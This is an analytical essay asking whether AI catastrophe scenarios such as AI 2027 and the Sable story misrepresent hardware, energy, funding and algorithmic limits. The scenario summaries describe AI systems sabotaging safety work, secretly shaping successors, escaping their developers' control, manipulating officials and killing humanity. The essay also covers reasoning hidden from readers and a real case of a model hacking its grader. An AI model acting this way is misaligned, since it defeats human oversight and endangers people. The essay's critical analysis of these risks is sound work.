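# Do AI catastrophe scenarios misrepresent what computers can do, and do they shape what people believe about AI?

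## What are AI catastrophe scenarios, and what do they assume about machines?

An AI catastrophe scenario is a story, forecast or public warning that describes how artificial intelligence could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Novelists and film-makers wrote the early ones, and philosophers, forecasters and employees of AI companies have since written others. Critics say these scenarios assume machines that nobody could build and give the public a false picture of what AI can do.

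Nearly all AI catastrophe scenarios involve two kinds of machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is one that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The scenarios usually get from the first to the second through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that happens when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. In most versions, catastrophe follows because the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend.

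Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them as a list of instructions, so misalignment is less odd than it may sound. They start with a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, and run a training process that keeps changing the weights until the network's outputs score well. They can test the result, but they can't look up its aims in the code because nobody wrote them there. Training also takes a lot of compute, which is the amount of calculation available for, or used in, training and running AI systems. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

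AI catastrophe scenarios come in roughly four kinds, which differ in how much engineering detail they include. Fiction needs almost none. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war, and the film doesn't have to explain how the network works. A thought experiment makes one assumption and follows its consequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and asked what would happen to everything else, including people. His thought experiment doesn't depend on whether anyone could build such a machine. A detailed forecast gives dates and quantities for each step, so events can prove it wrong. A warning by an industry insider may have no plot and be persuasive because of the speaker's job. One example is the resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which was behind the online panic that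 Axios described in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Two of the best-known recent scenarios are a forecast written as a story and an argument with a story in the middle.

### AI 2027, step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published five research supplements alongside the story. *AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal and also says that "much of this is guesswork", and both statements are fair, though they apply to different chapters.

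The first chapter describes machines much like those available in April 2025. Customers could already pay for Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, and Devin, a coding agent. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine slightly better successors that still bungle tasks. They forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which Operator had scored 38%.

Next comes growth in compute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind this step, counts the world's AI chips in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024. Dean expects the world stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Two factors make up that rate. Chips get 1.35 times more efficient each year, which continues a trend that the research group Epoch AI had measured, and factories turn out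 1.65 times more of them, which is Dean's estimate from the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. So this step extends measured trends. (Epoch AI's own count of the world stock had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).)

The leading company's supply of compute grows faster than the world's, about 40-fold by December 2027, because Dean also expects its share of the total to rise roughly four-fold. OpenBrain's training runs draw on this supply. For comparison, GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. The compute and dates below are from Dean. The last column, from Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would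 without AI help.

| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10²⁷ | not given |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 4×10²⁷ | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 2×10²⁸ | 3 |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | a further 10²⁸ | 4, later 25 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | a further 10²⁸ | 50 |

Agent-2 therefore uses a thousand times the compute of GPT-4. Dean describes the forecasts of how many chips exist and who holds them as "relatively informed" and separate from the story. Dean says the forecasts of how a company divides its chips among tasks, and hence of its training runs, depend much more on AI improving as fast as it does in the story.

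The scenario starts to depend on more than trends when AI automates coding. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The evidence for the date comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On coding tasks, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that, if the trend keeps speeding up, AI systems will by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person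 years, a stricter standard than METR's 50%.

Two years of steady four-month doublings would multiply a time horizon by 64, turning one hour into eight working days, which is far short of years. The scenario extends the measured trend but needs it to accelerate, with the doubling time itself continuing to shrink. It also needs success on METR's tidy test problems to carry over to a real company's messy software. The forecast includes an estimate of the gap between test problems and real software, and the forecasters say they are highly uncertain about what time horizon a superhuman coder would need.

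The coder also depends on two inventions, which the story places in March 2027. The first, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call "neuralese", changes how models reason. AI models of 2025 reasoned by writing out their intermediate steps as text, a "chain of thought" that people can read. Each word or piece of a word, picked from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. The vectors inside the model hold thousands of numbers of about 16 bits each, so feeding those vectors straight back into the model could pass along over a thousand times more information per step than text does. Researchers at Meta had tried this in 2024, but as far as Kokotajlo and colleagues knew, no leading company used it in its best models.

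The other invention is a wider use of a method called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer lets a model spend far more effort than usual on a problem (by thinking longer, running many copies and carefully selecting the best answer), then trains a new model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats the process. A version of this method made AlphaGo superhuman at the board game Go, where the rules determine who has won. In the story, the method also works on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

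Of the two, neuralese matters more to the ending, because it stops people from reading what the AI is thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the first systems to automate AI research may still reason in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

The scenario then posits something new, that AI research is automated within months. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human thinking speed. The authors date each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it, then dividing that time by how much AI speeds up the research. At a fifty-fold speed-up, a step that would take people four years takes about a month. The method is transparent, but the speed-ups are all estimates, because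 nobody in 2025 had measured AI making AI research anywhere near fifty times faster. The authors think the pace through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they show.

The last two columns of the table show that training compute only doubles between Agent-2 and Agent-4, while the speed-up goes from 3 to 50. OpenBrain needs the hardware to begin, but the explosion itself comes from better algorithms, so the scenario depends on there being a great many left to find. An appendix to the scenario works through what happens if there are not. If ordinary research would have run into hard limits after five to ten years, AI research at a hundred times the speed would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days and then stop. The chip forecasts are the best-supported part of the story, and doubting them is a less fundamental criticism than doubting how much the algorithms can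 still improve.

*AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving in December 2027 in one ending and in April 2028 in the other. The the plot also depends on an assumption about the AI's aims. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, and the trainers could check honesty only in narrow areas. There was some precedent for this, as OpenAI researchers had caught a model cheating on its own grading system during training, with "let's hack" written in its chain of thought. But the plot requires a model that secretly designs its successor to serve its own ends, which goes well beyond gaming a test. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that the team had given the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

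The two endings split in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. By then, the safety team has found signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, someone has leaked the memo to the *New York Times*, and China, which stole Agent-2 in February, is two months behind.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on using Agent-4, which then builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests. Agent-5 wins officials' trust through what the scenario describes as ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. In 2028 Agent-5 directs the building of robot factories, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 it and its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart arrange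 a sham peace treaty. In mid-2030, when the economy no longer needs people, their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. These events have no precedent, but *AI 2027* does offer reference points for the factories. For example, it cites the conversion of car plants to make aircraft in the Second World War, and assumes about five times that speed. It also notes that a modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars within a year.

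In the "slowdown" ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model called Safer-1 that has to think in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Because the researchers can read its thoughts, they can see which training methods produce the aims they want, and later models are aligned. Humans survive, ruled by whoever sits on the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they do not recommend this branch, and that the race ending seemed most plausible to them. According to AXRP's interview with Lifland, they tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't depend on fixing alignment in two or three months, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

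In a note of 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027, the year in the scenario's title, was their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50%, were "somewhat longer". Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still expect AGI to come later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts the medians at publication at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. On the day the scenario was published, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. He added that they had kept the date partly because "it would be annoying to change".

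Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to give their best guess on the large questions in the story (the timing, whether the AI would be misaligned, how far governments would get involved) and then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. That is a reasonable way to write a forecast, but a reader can't tell from a vivid paragraph alone whether it describes a considered estimate or a detail added to fill out the story.

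### The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The second of its three parts is a story about Sable, an AI that SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes as an advanced reasoning model. A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of mathematics problems. While working on them, Sable begins to act on aims of its own. It gets copies of itself running outside the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually causes a global pandemic in several waves. The survivors rely more and more on AI labour. Sable makes itself into a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

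Sable clearly descends from the AI systems of 2025 but has added abilities. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a 40-minute video version, explains that the video makers cut some of these abilities because the most powerful models of the day lacked them, though such models could plausibly gain them within a few years. One was reasoning in raw numerical vectors, which *AI 2027* calls neuralese. The story is not based on a dated forecast of chips or time horizons.

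On their book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the book's scenario "isn't a prediction". Under *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say that it was plausible and easy to write. They set it in the near future because a later date would have meant inventing more technology, and they call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the strange course real events will take. They also sketch other openings. In one, AI progress stalls for years before somebody finds a new algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough, and AI systems slowly take over more of the economy until they could cut humans out if they tried.

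Yudkowsky and Soares do predict the ending. They describe the path as a "hard call" but the destination as an "easy call", since they think nearly all paths lead to the same place. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they claim that by default, whoever builds superhuman AI loses control of it, with consequences bad enough to threaten humanity's survival. This prediction is far more confident than anything in *AI 2027*, where Kokotajlo and colleagues thought both of their endings plausible. It is also harder to check. If 2027 and 2028 pass without an intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo and colleagues will have been wrong about the year they thought most likely, but that will not count against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction.

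*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering parables and a fictional AI where a reader would expect evidence. This is a bit unfair as an objection to the Sable story, because they say that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case". Still, a single story can only show that one path to catastrophe is coherent, not that other paths also end there, and they concede that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing. Lawfare's review lists three questions that would have to be settled first: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

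### Three charges that critics run together

People who dismiss a scenario as "science fiction" may mean any of three things, and often mean all of them.

People who say that AI catastrophe scenarios misrepresent computers may mean that the machines described cannot be built. Perhaps chips or electricity will run short, or perhaps some of the necessary problems are intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve them grow too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer. They may instead mean that the scenarios credit existing systems with understanding, plans or reliability that they lack. Or they may mean that the scenarios mislead their audience, regardless of what is written in them. Two related concerns are the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI causes now, and framing, in which a change of emphasis may change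 how people judge the same subject.

*AI 2027* shows how each charge could hold without the other two. First, if the leap from superhuman coder to superintelligence is impossible because the algorithms reach their limits early, the machines in the later chapters could never exist. The opening chapter's clumsy agents would still describe the AI of 2025 accurately, and a reader who understood the rest as a guess about the future would believe nothing false about the AI on their phone.

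A scenario could be right that the leap is possible and still misdescribe existing chatbots. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that chatbots that invent citations sometimes know the citations are fake, and so are lying. Most accounts treat such inventions as honest mistakes. If the usual account is right, the footnote is wrong about present machines, but that has no bearing on what anyone can build by 2030. The error also need not mislead readers who heed another footnote, in which they warn that their remarks on the inner workings of these networks include speculation.

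*AI 2027* misled at least some journalists. AI Futures Project lists articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that implied its forecasters had been confident of reaching some AI milestone in 2027. The *Inc* headline said an expert had predicted that AI would end humanity that year, but even in the scenario's race ending, people die in 2030. The headline gave readers a false belief about the forecast, even if every machine in the story can be built and every sentence about 2025 is accurate. The publications share the blame with AI Futures Project, which put its most likely year in the title, kept it there after the lead author's median had moved to 2028, and added a plain explanation to the foreword seven months later.

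## Could foreseeable hardware run the systems the scenarios describe?

Arguments that nobody could build the machines in these scenarios usually start with chips. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) gave an early and full version in *AI Dangers*, published in a magazine for computer scientists. They wrote that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had inferred superintelligence from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They rejected this inference because growth in chip speed would eventually hit "the constraints of space, time, and the laws of physics", and because even while that growth lasted, faster chips did not mean smarter software, which improved in irregular spurts. Dubhashi and Lappin also objected to Bostrom's paperclip argument, which doesn't need Moore's law, because it rested on "mere logical possibility", with nothing like the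 risk estimates that scientists can make for climate change. They thought the chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future was exceedingly small.

Doubling every two years means growing about 1.4-fold a year. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Companies did this by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. Performance per dollar has risen only 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, so most of the growth came from spending.

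Dubhashi and Lappin were therefore right that chip speed alone would not advance AI very far, but the scenarios written since don't depend on that alone. Their point about data has held up less well. Most successes at the time relied on hand-labelled examples, and Dubhashi and Lappin noted that most of the world's data is unlabelled. Language models avoided the need for such labels by learning to predict the next word of ordinary text.

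Exponential growth still has to end. A scenario depends on whether the machines it describes become possible before then, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

### How much energy does a calculation need?

Under the laws of physics, erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia H100, a chip built for neural networks, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at about 700 watts, so it uses about 7×10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, so chips appear to have a great deal of room to become more efficient.

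Chips have less room to become more energy-efficient because one operation erases many bits. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about a thousand logic gates, and most gates discard information every time they work, since two signals go in and one comes out. A thousand erasures take at least 2.9×10⁻¹⁸ joules, which cuts the room for improvement to about 240,000-fold. Each bit also needs a safety margin, or heat will flip it at random. If that margin requires a hundred times the minimum energy, the room for improvement shrinks to 2,400-fold. The chip must also send signals along its wires and fetch numbers from memory, which often takes more energy than the arithmetic.

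These numbers are rounded, and different assumptions about gates or margins would change the answer by a factor of ten in either direction. Circuits that avoid erasing information could in principle beat the limit, but nobody makes AI chips that way. *AI 2027* only requires chips to get 1.35 times better each year, or about 2.5-fold over three years. That improvement would leave chips well short of the energy limit, so the limit doesn't determine whether the scenario could happen.

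Another comparison is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, so we can't work out its energy per operation. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the amount of computing, including counting the signals that pass between neurons and scaling up from computer models of small pieces of brain tissue. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain can do, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as a reasonable range, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

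The table shows how much depends on the choice. Its last column uses the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

| Brain's computing (FLOP per second) | Brain's energy per operation (joules) | Brain's efficiency relative to the accelerator | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2×10⁻¹² | about a third | 150 million |
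| 10¹⁵ | 2×10⁻¹⁴ | 35 times | 1.5 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 2×10⁻¹⁶ | 3,500 times | 15,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2×10⁻²⁰ | 35 million times | 1 or 2 |

Even by the highest estimate in Carlsmith's range, one existing data centre can do as much raw calculation as a human brain. Human-level thought would also require the right software, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard to create.

### Memory and the cost of moving data

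Counting the operations a chip can perform overstates what it can do, because it can't work on numbers that haven't arrived yet. Dettmers (2025), a researcher known for making neural networks run on less memory, starts from this point in the blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers argues that people who discuss superintelligence treat computation as an abstraction when it is a physical process. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less to make moving data across a chip or between chips more efficient. In Dettmers's view, the value for money of graphics processors, the chips behind modern AI, peaked around 2018, and manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements. Dettmers expects AI systems to keep growing for perhaps one or two more years.

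The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, each thinking fifty times faster than a person, show what memory does to a calculation like this. Suppose the model uses a trillion weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), and that a person thinks at ten tokens a second. Each weight takes about two operations, so a copy producing 500 tokens a second needs

2 × 10¹² × 500 = 10¹⁵ operations per second,

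which is one whole accelerator. The 300,000 copies would then fill a fifth of Colossus 2.

But the hardware also has to read all trillion weights for every token. At one byte per weight, that is a terabyte read 500 times a second, and an H100 can read only about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. A single copy would therefore need about 150 chips, with more than 99% of their arithmetic capacity idle. Running about 150 copies together on those chips would let one reading of the weights serve all of them, so each copy would again need roughly one chip. Real systems need more than that, because each copy also needs memory for its own work and the chips have to exchange data. If they needed five times as many chips, the copies would just about fit in Colossus 2. Memory limits therefore make the scenario more expensive to run, but they don't rule it out.

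Dettmers's claim about value for money is easier to test. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This pattern fits the idea of one-off improvements quite well, but the doubling doesn't fit the idea that they are over. Chips have gained speed partly by using shorter numbers. Designers have gone from 32 bits to 8 and are now moving to 4, so they can't keep halving for much longer. Dettmers is right about this limit, which *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique posted to an online forum, also points out.

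The reader dirk bruere (2025) objected in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* that Dettmers's post ignores analog chips such as memristors, which store a number as an electrical resistance and can calculate with it in place. These chips may turn out to be far more efficient, but no near-term scenario relies on them. A better reply is that a company whose chips stop improving can buy more of them. How many more depends on factories, power stations and investors.

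### Factories and electricity

In an earlier online comment, which he wrote as a PhD student, Dettmers argued that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation. He said a chip packed that tightly would overheat, and that even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it, because memory built in layers already failed so often that it was barely worth making. His argument may well rule out a superintelligence the size of a head, but it matters less for machines that fill a warehouse, as they do in all the recent scenarios. Manufacturers have also since learned to stack memory chips, and the resulting high-bandwidth memory is now standard in AI accelerators.

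So far, AI chip production has grown fast enough to match Dean's forecast, which requires the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, though that is down from about 6 times in 2023, when the first rush of orders followed ChatGPT's release.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. The largest data centres of late 2026 draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that a site of that size takes around two years to build. In a discussion of *AI 2027* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, one reader complained that the scenario treats power as something a company can just buy, when most planned grid growth already has a customer and new sites must wait for transformers, turbines and permits. The reader thought that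 even companies that generate their own power could not add 100 gigawatts by 2027. Others answered that AI companies have the money to outbid everyone else. They do, but taking electricity from other users doesn't supply the transformers a new data centre needs. If Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents were all real H100s, they would draw 70 gigawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but cooling adds to the total.

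A single company needs far less than the world's total. Agent-2 takes 2×10²⁸ FLOP to train. Colossus 2, a real data center, would do about 6×10²⁰ operations a second at 40% of its peak speed and finish in a little under 13 months, compared with about a year in the story. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Hyperion could then do the further 10²⁸ FLOP that Agent-3 needs in under three months, but it would reach that capacity several months after the date in the story. The hardware is plainly foreseeable, but I expect real training runs to be smaller or slower than this, because the comparison assumes that a company gives a whole site to one run while customers are paying to use the same chips.

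### Who pays for it after 2028?

*Comments on "AI 2027"* criticizes the forecast behind the story, mainly over the money it would require. The forecasters assumed that if the superhuman coder doesn't arrive by 2028, growth would slow but continue, with compute increasing by a factor of 2.35 a year and algorithms improving by a factor of 1.5. Better chips supply a factor of 1.35 of the compute growth, so research spending would still have to grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, down from 2.6. Starting from OpenAI's $4 billion in 2024, one company's research spending would reach $70 billion in 2027, $183 billion in 2028 and $528 billion in 2030.

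The critic finds this implausible. Venture capital investment in business software worldwide totaled $155 billion in 2024, less than the 2028 bill for one company that had never made a profit. Google is profitable, but the critic estimates it would need about $1.2 trillion in new revenue to cover the cost in 2028. The critic therefore expects an "AI winter" in which spending falls by a factor of ten or more and algorithmic progress slows with it. The superhuman coder might still arrive on time if it needs the compute of 2027, but might not arrive until the mid-2030s if it needs that of 2028.

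One of the scenario's authors replied that the growth rates after 2028 were "quick guesses" and that a plateau was plausible. The author didn't think a plateau would change the median forecast much, and had already put a 10% chance on arrival after 2050. But the author doubted that funding would collapse, because if AI were close to AGI in 2027, it would be earning more and investors would keep paying. The critic answered that investors want profit, and that being close to AGI isn't the same as making one. Another participant pointed out that if every company had to cut research together, none would lose its place to a rival, so the companies might survive a slowdown even if it made the forecast wrong.

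As of late 2026, the cuts have not come. Epoch AI still estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and judges that the growth in compute is likely to continue through 2030. This doesn't settle the argument, because the critic expected the trouble in 2027 and 2028, when the sums get much larger. The critic is surely right that the forecast depends on spending. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced tests has depended on using more expensive models, so a company that could no longer increase its spending would probably progress more slowly. How much more slowly would depend on how far software can improve without new chips.

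### Can software improve fast enough on a fixed stock of chips?

*AI 2027* needs an answer to this even if the money never runs out, because its explosion happens in a few months, too quickly for anyone to build many more data centres. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, explains that many models of an explosion turn on one number, *r*:

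*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of the inputs to AI research.

If AI systems do all the research and double the efficiency of their own software, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. How much more depends on *r*. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last. The doubled workforce finishes it in 70% of the time, so progress keeps speeding up. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the work and twice the time, so progress keeps slowing. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last.

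The simple model leaves out the chips that AI researchers need for experiments, in addition to the chips they run on. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips doesn't double the number of large experiments they can run. If experiments limit the pace of research, the extra researchers add little, and the intelligence explosion may stall even where the simple model predicts that it will accelerate.

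There is also a problem with how people estimate *r*, a point Davidson credits partly to writers at Epoch AI. Many improvements save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, saves about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but cuts the compute needed by a factor of four at 10²⁵. In recent years companies discovered such tricks and then scaled up, so part of the measured gains came from the growth in compute and would not occur during an explosion on fixed hardware.

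Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each new model with the last one, and compute doesn't grow much in between. In another invented example, a company triples its training compute between 2025 and 2026. Its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones when measured in the usual way, but 2.5 times as efficient when measured at the 2025 scale. In terms of growth rates, that difference lowers *r* by about a quarter. An *r* of 2 would stay well above 1, but an *r* of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1. Davidson's reply therefore works only if *r* is comfortably above 1 to begin with.

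There is some evidence that scale matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the different combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Estimates for the industry as a whole are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, which range from just under 3 to 4 times a year. Part of the difference could be that gains are larger at larger scale, but Patel and Han also used only public methods and a different set of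 tests, so the comparison is weak evidence for this.

They interpret the result the same way. They suggest that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory, and that kind of progress is of little use to someone who can't get more chips. Better data is a more promising route to an intelligence explosion. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of the work on data consists of trying a different mix of text and seeing whether the model improves, which automated researchers could do in bulk. But each trial still uses compute, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how well AI-written text can replace human text once that runs out.

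### What the 2026 pretraining data adds

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Outsiders rarely see such measurements from AI companies. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with an example. Given "I really like", a model assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every token in a text the model hasn't seen. A lower loss means better predictions.

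OpenAI tested 13 models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen at a rate of 17% a year since. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

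This is evidence against the view that pretraining had stalled, and it came within the one or two years that Dettmers allowed for further growth. It is much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used its spare compute. The earlier record is consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. If gw is right, the rapid improvement should end once OpenAI has worked through the backlog. Mowshowitz also reports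 the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in December, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the curve doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. That stage has its own hardware limits. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding it at the current rate for only another year or two. Yet Epoch AI's combined index of finished models' test results has kept rising by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared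 with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

OpenAI's chart is hard to use in the argument about fixed hardware because it plots loss against the date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the recent fall in loss came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. Davidson wants the companies to publish a similar figure, the performance of their newest algorithms at last year's scale.

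## Do the limits of software or of computation itself rule the scenarios out?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof that building a human-like AI is an intractable problem. If they are right, more chips and better algorithms would not help. Their claim goes much further than Dubhashi and Lappin's complaint that superintelligence was only a logical possibility, because it covers every learning method anyone could invent.

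### A proof that nobody can learn a mind from data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person did in it. Dr. Ingenia draws examples from *D*, the full distribution of human behaviour, and has to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in memory, for which

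Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the subset a person might show in situation *s*, and *A*(*s*) is what the program does. The program must pick a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If there were 100 behaviours and people might show any of five in each situation, guessing would succeed 5% of the time, and a program that managed 6% could pass. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as the chance of finding one isn't vanishingly small.

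Van Rooij and colleagues also give Dr. Ingenia error-free examples and allow any learning method, present or future. They assume that a suitable program exists, because they accept that human thought is a form of computation. If even this simplified task is intractable, they argue, the real one must be harder.

Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems for which none is known. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists.

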